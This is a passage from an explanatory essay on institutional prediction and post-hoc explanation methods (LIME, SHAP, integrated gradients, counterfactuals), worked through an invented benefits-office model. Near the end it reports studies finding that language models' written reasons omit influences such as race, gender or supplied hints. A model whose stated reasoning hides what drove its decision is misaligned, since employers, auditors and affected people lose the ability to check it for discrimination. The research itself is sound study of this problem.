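The process settles where the prediction equals the result, so p = 0.10 + 0.4p and p = 0.10/0.6, or about 0.167. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it would change nothing. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find them accurate. But of the 167 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, only 100 would have happened at the lowest rate. The prediction caused the other 67, which account for 0.067 of the 0.167 predicted risk. The lender could detect this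 by randomly charging some of these borrowers a different rate, but not by checking the model's accuracy.

Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explains that repeated updating is certain to converge if the outcome moves by less than the prediction does. Here the outcome moves by 0.4 for every 1 that the prediction moves. If it moved by 1.2 instead, each round would push the prediction higher until it reached 1.

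A stable prediction may not have the smallest error. In the example, predicting a risk of 0 would give an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.139 at the stable point. That prediction is too low, since 10% of the borrowers still default, but it keeps interest rates down, so fewer borrowers default and the average error is smaller. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the stable model is the worst available by this measure.

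A prediction can also prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. If DWP's child maintenance model flags an arrangement as likely to fail and caseworkers save it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A later model trained on these cases may rate similar families as low risk, and the office may stop helping them.

The size of these effects depends on what the institution does. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared similar defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases happened to reach strict or lenient bail judges. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), they report that detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job later. It had no net effect on future crime. But if another classifier later uses convictions as a feature, a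 defendant who was convicted because she was detained will get a higher score.

### Whether institutions should predict at all

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), they examine eight consequential examples and argue that the same set of problems affects all of them. Some of these problems also arose in Rotterdam and the American hospitals, such as targets that do not match what the institution cares about and training data that does not match the people it assesses. They add that life outcomes are hard to predict, and that a proper appeals process reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Because redesigning the software does not easily solve these problems,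 they want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful.

They also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wisconsin's schools offer some evidence. The state gives schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out, but the score does not show a school how to keep that pupil. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), by Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues, evaluated almost a decade of results. The scores ranked pupils accurately, but the researchers could not rule out that the system had no effect on graduation. They also calculated that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts.

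The strongest reply is that people also make predictions, often badly. A judge deciding on bail must estimate whether a defendant will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a hearing. The researchers estimated that following the model could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed hearings. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

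The researchers could not know whether the jailed defendants would have turned up in court, just as a lender cannot know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Judges also see things that are not in the file. Suppose a group of young men have identical records, and a judge releases only those whose families come to court. Of the released men, 20% miss their hearing, but 40% of the jailed men, who lack family support, might have missed theirs. A model trained on the released men would estimate the jailed men's risk at 20% and wrongly recommend releasing them.

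Kleinberg and colleagues could partly get around this because cases reached judges more or less at random. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the model choose ten more to jail. They know what the remaining 80 did because the lenient judge released them all. If 8 of them missed a hearing, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge. In the real comparisons, the model did choose better.

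This method works only for jailing additional people. The main estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about what those people would have done. The researchers tested how wrong the assumptions could be, but the study was still a simulation.

The bail study is still a good answer to anyone who would reject a classifier merely because it is often wrong. If a judge has to decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with how well she would do without it. The study is a weaker answer to Wang and colleagues' other objections, because it assumes the court must choose between jail and release. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah, reports that text message reminders in New York City reduced missed hearings by 21%. The recipients had summonses for minor offences, so the effect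 might differ for defendants facing jail. But a court can send reminders to everyone without predicting who will need one.

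## How explanations are computed after the decision

An institution that uses an opaque model can still try to explain its results. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model has been trained. The procedure needs the person's record and either the model itself or a way to send it records and see the scores. Most procedures also need something to compare the record with, such as a typical applicant. The output is a number for each feature, a shaded image, or an altered record that would have had a different result.

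"The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," write the computer scientists Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The invented benefits office's Model 1 therefore needs no post-hoc explanation, but this makes it a good test case, because we can compare what each method returns with the formula:

score = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.05M + 0.40MI

A stands for a missed appointment, M for a move in the past year and I for an irregular income. The woman under investigation has all three and scores 0.60, above the threshold of 0.30.

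### One result or the whole model

Some explanations describe a whole model, such as the list of features that Rotterdam's alderman published, with age as the most important. Developers can also train a small decision tree to imitate a larger model's results. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such imitations to simplified models in science, which are useful as long as people know where they stop being accurate. Developers have to trade off how simple the imitation is, how many cases it covers and how closely it matches the original.

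A description of how a model behaves overall can be inaccurate for every person it scores. Under Model 1, an irregular income adds 0.40 to the score of a person who has moved and nothing to anyone else's. If a quarter of recipients have moved, the average effect is 0.10, which is not the effect on any recipient. A regulator may find the average useful, but the woman needs an explanation of her own result. Most of the methods below produce explanations of individual results, called local explanations.

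### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any classifier, because it only needs to see the scores. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
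2. Make many copies of the case, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best matches the recorded scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

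Here f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The user also sets the maximum number of parts g may use.

With three yes/no features, we can use all eight possible records instead of a random sample. Suppose that a copy's weight halves with each feature removed. The best fit is then

g = −0.13 + 0.10A + 0.32M + 0.27I

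The simple model gives the woman 0.56 rather than 0.60 because a plain sum cannot reproduce the term that multiplies M by I. The numbers also depend on σ, and neither the model nor the woman's record determines which σ is right. If the weight is divided by ten for each feature removed, the simple model assigns 0.41 to the move and 0.36 to irregular income.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for people who know the subject and have to decide whether to trust a prediction, such as a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu. It can also help developers, as it did with a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples,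 and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest assessing a whole model by explaining a small set of cases chosen to cover its most important features.

The time LIME takes to explain a result depends on the number of altered copies it makes and how long the classifier takes to score each one. In 2016, using 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one result from a model with 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one result from a large image network took about ten minutes. The choice of which parts of the input to remove also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal that the colour of the whole picture was responsible.

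### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Another approach uses the Shapley value, a 1953 concept from cooperative game theory. It is economists' standard way to divide a joint cost or gain fairly among the people who contributed to it. To apply it to a classifier, we treat the features as the contributors and divide the score among them.

The calculation begins with a baseline, which is the record that stands for the absence of the features. For Model 1, take a recipient with none of the three features, who scores 0.05. We then give this recipient the woman's features one at a time and note how much the score rises at each step. The order matters, because irregular income adds nothing before the move and 0.40 after it. We therefore go through every possible order and take the average:

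| Order in which features are added | Missed appointment | Move | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, M, I | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| A, I, M | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| M, A, I | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| M, I, A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| I, A, M | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| I, M, A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The three values add up to 0.55, the difference between the woman's score and the baseline's. The move's value is the 0.05 it adds on its own plus half of the 0.40 it adds jointly with irregular income.

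The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They showed that several existing methods, including LIME, explain a result as a sum with one number per feature. They also proved that Shapley values are the only such numbers with three properties. The numbers and the baseline add up to the score. A feature absent from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

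The proof also connects SHAP to LIME. If LIME's closeness weights follow a particular formula, its best fit gives the Shapley values. For Model 1, the formula requires g to match the scores of the baseline and the woman exactly, and gives the other six records equal weight. The best fit is then 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20, as in the table.

### What a feature's absence means

The uniqueness proof does not settle which baseline to use. The office might compare the woman with a recipient who also has an irregular income, on the grounds that their circumstances are more alike:

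| The baseline has | Baseline score | Missed appointment | Move | Irregular income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the features | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| an irregular income only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| a move only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All three rows are correct, but they explain different things. The second explains why the woman scored higher than someone who also had an irregular income but stayed at the same address, so her irregular income cannot be part of the explanation. An office that sends out such numbers without the baseline omits information the reader needs to interpret them.

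SHAP users often average over many baselines drawn from past cases. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives an example from lending. A customer with a new account and no mortgage could find a comparison with the average customer, who may own a home and have an older account, less useful than a comparison with people in a similar financial position.

Another version handles absent features by averaging the scores of everyone who shares the features in S, so the result also depends on which features tend to occur together. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applied it to a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten available features, and all seven still got non-zero values. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model uses sex or age. Replacing absent features with those of a fixed baseline, as in the tables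 above, always gives an unused feature a value of zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and proposes a checklist for researchers to report them. Even when the assumptions are stated, the numbers can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a broad class of models.

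### The cost of Shapley values

Exact calculation requires a score for every combination of features. Model 1 has eight combinations and a model with 20 features has about a million. For Rotterdam's 315 features, the number of combinations has 95 digits. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids this by scoring only a sample of combinations and fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. Running the model usually takes more time than fitting the sum, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), so users want the smallest possible sample.

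Some types of model allow shortcuts. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a method for decision trees that finds the values for all features together by working through the questions in each tree. Rotterdam's model had at most 4,500 questions, so this should be quick. For a plain weighted sum with independent features, the value is simply

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

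In Burrell's spam filter, the word "our" had a weight of 0.50. If 30% of emails contained it, its value would be 0.50 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.35 in an email with the word and −0.15 in an email without it.

Lundberg and Lee present SHAP as a way to help users trust a model and developers improve it. SHAP is most useful to people who work directly with a model's scores, such as lenders who use them to set interest rates. SHAP values do not account for the decision threshold, so they do not show whether any one feature changed the decision.

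### Gradients and heat maps

Developers can explain a neural network's score faster by computing its gradient, which measures how quickly the score rises as each input increases slightly. If we treat Model 1's features as numbers that can vary between 0 and 1, the gradient at the woman's record is 0.10 for the missed appointment, 0.45 for the move and 0.40 for irregular income. These add up to 0.95, more than the 0.55 to be explained, because the joint effect of the move and irregular income is counted twice, once for each feature.

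A gradient can also understate a feature's contribution. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a person whose value is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve both problems with a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

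IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the move in Model 1, the gradient along the line is 0.05 + 0.40α, which averages 0.25. Irregular income gets 0.20 and the missed appointment 0.10. The numbers again add up to the difference from the baseline, and here they match the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always match. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is 0 for both, and a person has values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the person's values. Shapley values assign one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

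Integrated gradients usually requires between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. For an image 100 pixels square, estimating Shapley values takes 10,000 runs of the model to go through a single ordering of the pixels. But integrated gradients requires access to the network's internal calculations and does not work for decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

For images, the baseline is often a black image, and developers usually display the attributions as a heat map that shades each pixel by its attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The heat map highlighted apparent lesions in the retina, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. The researchers suggest that eye specialists could use such maps to decide borderline cases.

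Another popular heat map, *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses a late layer of the network, whose units each respond to some pattern in different parts of the image. If Aₖ is the map of where pattern k appears, and αₖ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, then

heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that only areas that support the result are shaded. The calculation is quick, but the map is coarse. In some standard networks it has only 14 by 14 squares, each covering a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels square. The map can show where the cat is, but it does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". A heat map of Wang and Kosinski's face classifier would have a similar limitation. It might highlight the area around a man's eyes without showing whether his glasses or the shape of his eyes mattered.

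### Counterfactuals: the nearest different result

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, instead of giving a number for each feature. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000. They designed the method to help affected people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. It also protects the lender's trade secrets, because the lender does not have to reveal how its model works.

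For the woman in the benefits office, we can try changing one feature at a time:

| Change to her record | New score | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|
| she kept the appointment | 0.50 | yes |
| she has a regular income | 0.20 | no |
| she did not move | 0.15 | no |

She would have been cleared if she had had a regular income or if she had not moved. Keeping the appointment would not have been enough, even though the missed appointment has a Shapley value of 0.10. Unlike the Shapley values, which explain the score, the counterfactuals explain the decision, so they depend on the threshold.

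Counterfactuals also leave things out. A letter that mentioned only the move would be true, but the woman would not learn that her income mattered equally to the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals. The office would also have to consider which changes are useful to her. She cannot undo the move, but Model 1 will stop counting it after a year.

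With more features, or features that can take many values, a computer has to search for the nearest record with the desired score. Wachter and colleagues look for the record x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual record, y′ is the desired score and d measures how far apart the two records are. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the new score is close enough to y′.

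The results depend heavily on the choice of the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. They first used the sum of squared differences as d. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Exam scores vary much more than grade averages, so a change of one point in each should not count equally. After they adjusted for this, the search returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of about 33.

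They recommend a different measure:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies among people. This formula tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation shorter. The formula needs adapting for yes/no features, since MADₖ is zero whenever most people have the same value. For Model 1, counting the changes is simpler.

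In the law school example, the search changed the race of every Black student shown to white, which is evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

The search is efficient for neural networks because it can follow the gradient. It is essentially the same search that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon, so it can also return a record that no real person could have. If a model can be run but not inspected, the computer has to try changes one after another. With 315 yes/no features, there are 315 single changes and 49,455 pairs of changes, which is manageable if the model is fast.

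### What lenders and public bodies use

A commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking law site, lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as the existing techniques for banks. It discusses *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper warning that limited explainability causes problems for financial firms and their regulators. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* calls the free SHAP software "ubiquitous". These sources do not show how many lenders use each method, or whether applicants ever see the results.

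The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms surveyed were using AI. Some firms buy it from suppliers. A firm that can only send records to a supplier's model and receive scores has to use explanation methods that need only those scores, such as LIME, Kernel SHAP or a counterfactual search. In August 2025, the BIS announced a project with the Hong Kong and UK regulators to develop prototypes that explain the models banks use, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

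Public bodies may not pass on an explanation even if they compute one. DWP's officials do not know which advance requests the model referred, so they presumably get no list of the features that led to a referral and cannot tell a claimant why the model referred her request.

### Reasons written by a language model

When the classifier is a language model, an institution can prompt it for reasons. An employer might get a rating of 3 out of 5 for an applicant, followed by a paragraph about gaps in her employment. Mittelstadt and colleagues listed explanations in ordinary language as a type of post-hoc explanation in 2019, but today's language models can generate them for almost any decision. The method adds only a few sentences of output and works with a rented model. Readers need no training in statistics, so the method may appeal to institutions that have to write to thousands of people.

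The model's written reasons can influence its rating only if it writes them first, because they then become part of the input from which it produces the rating. Even then, other things in the CV can influence the rating.

A language model can also write about another classifier's result. The benefits office could give the woman's Shapley values to a language model and ask for a letter in plain English. The letter would depend on the baseline used to compute those values and on whether the language model reported them correctly. An official could check the reporting by comparing the letter with the values.

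When the language model made the decision itself, there are no such numbers to check, and its written explanation does not have to account for the rating the way Shapley values add up to a score. But the employer can test the explanation like a counterfactual, by filling the gaps in the applicant's CV and asking for a new rating. Since the model may rate the same CV differently each time, the employer should have it rate both versions several times and compare the averages. If the average stays at 3, the gaps probably did not lower her rating, even though they were the stated reason.

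## What these explanations fail to show

In the invented benefits office, Model 1 gave the woman under investigation a score of 0.60. Measured against a recipient with none of the three features, her Shapley values were 0.10 for the missed appointment, 0.25 for the move and 0.20 for her irregular income. Suppose the office had used a different formula, Model 2:

score = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.25M + 0.20I

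She scores 0.60 again, and her three Shapley values are the same as before. Integrated gradients give the same numbers too. But the two models respond differently to a change in her record:

| Her record | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| as it is | 0.60, investigated | 0.60, investigated |
| with the appointment kept | 0.50, investigated | 0.50, investigated |
| with a regular income | 0.20, cleared | 0.40, investigated |
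| without the move | 0.15, cleared | 0.35, investigated |

A regular income would have cleared her under Model 1, but no single change would have cleared her under Model 2. Her three Shapley values are the same under both models, so she could not tell from a letter listing them whether a regular income would have cleared her. Across all recipients, Model 1 flags two of the eight possible kinds for investigation, while Model 2 flags five, including everyone who has moved.

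Model 2 is a plain sum, so a regular income lowers her score by exactly the Shapley value of 0.20. Under Model 1, a regular income removes the 0.40 that the move and the irregular income add jointly, but income's Shapley value is only half of that. If the office told her that its model was a plain sum, she could work out all eight scores from the three values and the baseline. Without that information, she can't tell which model the office uses, because the values fit both.

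### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that attributions can mislead people about the effect of a change applies to every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- Completeness: the numbers add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum with a separate term for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its term were the whole model.

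They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score or lower it. She looks at the attribution and picks one of these two hypotheses. Specificity is her chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of switching to the second when that is true. Both figures refer to the model on which she does worst. Whatever rule she uses to get from the attribution to her choice, the theorem says that

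specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An applicant who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a 50% chance under either hypothesis, so she also reaches 1.

The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the person but give her the same attribution. To see why this is possible, suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the baseline is 100 past applicants, half of them on about £20,000 and half on about £60,000. The applicant earns £20,000 and scores 0.5, which is also the average for the poorer half. An extra £1,000 would raise her score by 0.02, whatever the model gives the richer half. If it gives them 0.9, the baseline average is 0.7 and her income gets an attribution of −0.2. If it gives them 0.1, the average is 0.3 and her income gets +0.2. The attribution changes sign because the model scores people on about three times her income differently.

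The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the model could take almost any shape, as a neural network can. It doesn't cover Models 1 and 2, because their features are yes/no, but they still illustrate the weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for features with more than a few distinct values, which would include a count of late payments.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a given lender's attributions are misleading. For a linear model, they are reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors on average for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution did not match whether the curve was rising or falling at least a quarter of the time.

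They then tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score responded. They then checked whether the attributions would have predicted if raising the feature would raise the score, and if the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but often failed as well. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

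The gradient also does better for the woman in the benefits office. For irregular income, it is 0.40 under Model 1 and 0.20 under Model 2, which is exactly how much each score would fall if her income were regular. The gradient matches the change here because each score changes linearly when only one feature changes.

SHAP divides up the difference between a score and a baseline, and it does so correctly in all of these examples. A defender could say that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change, but people do use it for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival, but the values alone do not justify that conclusion.

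### What an explanation rules out

Counterfactuals and rules raise a similar problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) analyses them together with attributions. It assumes that the person receiving the explanation already knows her score and the class of models the institution might be using, such as decision trees with at most three questions per person. Many models in that class would give her the same score. An explanation is informative if the models that fit both the score and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the score alone.

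They measure complexity by how well a set of models can match random labels, a standard measure called Rademacher complexity. Pick n people at random and label each of them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then find the model in the set whose scores, which lie between −1 and 1, match the labels best:

R = average of [ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is person i's label, f(xᵢ) is her score, and the average runs over many draws of people and labels. If the set contains a model for every possible labelling, R is 1. Suppose an explanation shows that the model gives a score of 1 to a certain half of the population. Those scores match the coin tosses only by luck and contribute nothing on average, so R falls to 0.5.

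By this standard, an explanation can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and still be useless. "We selected you because your score was 0.60" is faithful, but it doesn't help the woman rule out any more models.

Günther and colleagues prove results for several kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "people who moved and have an irregular income are investigated", together with the share of matching cases for which the rule holds.

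| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | a function whose gradient is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by a local search | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

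The proofs depend on the class of models being large. A smooth function can bend arbitrarily sharply, so its gradient at the woman's record can be set to any value without changing the score of anyone in the random sample. Her SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and the scores of records that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a separate tiny compartment that contains no such records and barely affects the average, so it can match any labels while her SHAP values stay the same.

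Limiting the depth removes this freedom. A tree with a maximum depth of three has at most eight compartments. The woman's score uses up one, leaving seven for matching random labels. A counterfactual uses up another, leaving six, so it reduces how well the remaining models can match random labels.

These results assume that the institution is honest and computes its explanations exactly, so faster computers or better intentions would not change them. They are less bleak in practice because every tree in use has some maximum depth. An office could easily give its explanations some formal content by disclosing this limit. It is unclear whether that content would be useful in practice. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can so far establish only whether an explanation contains information, not how much.

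### Earlier warnings

Researchers had noticed problems with explanations well before these theorems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that explains its results ought to change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the later layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any classifier. Someone who saw the outline of a bird on such a map could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

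Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six popular attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included records of criminal defendants and loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for the same prediction. Many practitioners told the researchers they handled such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as going with a method they liked.

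*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains much of the disagreement by showing that eight methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the complicated model around the case with a simpler one. They differ in how large an area they match and how they measure the error, so two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. For the woman's irregular income under Model 1, the gradient gave 0.40, LIME gave 0.27, and SHAP gave 0.20 or 0.00 depending on the baseline.

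### The institution chooses the explanation

A developer looking for faults in a classifier can try several explanation methods and keep whichever is useful. She and the explanation's provider want the same thing, and are often the same person. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most people who demand an explanation do not share the provider's interests. A refused loan applicant may want to contest the decision while the lender wants to defend it, yet the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the baseline.

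If the benefits office worries about complaints that it targets people with irregular incomes, it can choose the baseline that gives the woman's irregular income a Shapley value of 0.00. Everything in the letter would be true, and she could not show that the baseline was wrong. Institutions can also manipulate the model itself so that its explanations look acceptable when its decisions are not.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the purposes of transparency laws in such conflicts. Their argument is strongest where the institution is free to choose the explanation method and the baseline. A regulator could fix both in advance, which would prevent the office from picking the most convenient comparison. But this would not help the woman tell Model 1 from Model 2, because both models give her the same values when the method and baseline are the same.

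Affected people might also try to check explanations by comparing them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor, or a group of users, who collect decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. They prove that this can take an enormous number of cases when the model has many features, because a local explanation applies only to people similar to the one who received it. If each explanation covers one person in 100,000, about 99% of the explanations in a set of 1,000 cases will cover no other case in the set, so the auditor can't test them.

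### Testing the reasons that language models write

A language model's written justification may not match what caused its decision. Researchers test this by changing a detail in the input and, if the decision changes, checking whether the justification mentions that detail.

Karvonen and Marks did this in the CV experiment described earlier. They gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names, and told the models in various ways not to discriminate. In some versions, the models had to write a short justification before answering yes or no. Where interview rates differed significantly, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had another language model read them. They found no mention of race or gender.

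They then looked more closely at a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length before answering. In the setting they chose, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11% more often. The decision on 63 CVs changed when the signs of race or gender did, and the model's reasoning never mentioned this influence. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but random changes would not favour the same groups so consistently.

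The stated reasons may still have been true, though incomplete. If a model rejects a borderline applicant and the explanation lists her lack of experience, that may well have counted against her. But an employer who reads the justifications to check for discrimination will find nothing wrong.

Asking for a justification can also change the decision. When the prompt included a description of Meta's company culture, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9% if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to write their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Writing reasons evidently affected the models' decisions, but the reasons did not reveal what else had affected those decisions.

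Tests outside hiring have had similar results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints about the answer. When the hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model cannot solve a problem without working through the steps. CV screening is not such a problem, because a plausible justification is easy to write for either decision. An experiment by Chen and colleagues does not really test the suggestion, because it gave models hints that let them skip the steps. The models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions, which would otherwise seem to count against the suggestion.

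In both studies, the researchers chose in advance which influences to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin, David Chanin and colleagues automated the search for influences. They used language models to propose details that might matter, varied those details in the inputs, and flagged the ones that changed decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. In simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, the flagged details included fluency in Spanish and how formally an applicant wrote, neither of which an employer would probably have thought to look for.

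### Asking the model directly

The benefits office can change the woman's income entry to regular and run the model again to see whether that would have cleared her. This takes one run and gives the right answer for both models. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model until you have the answer.

For a single feature this is cheap. Suppose that a model's score never changes faster than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the score by more than 1%. If it can, her chance of finding out with n random queries is

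1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

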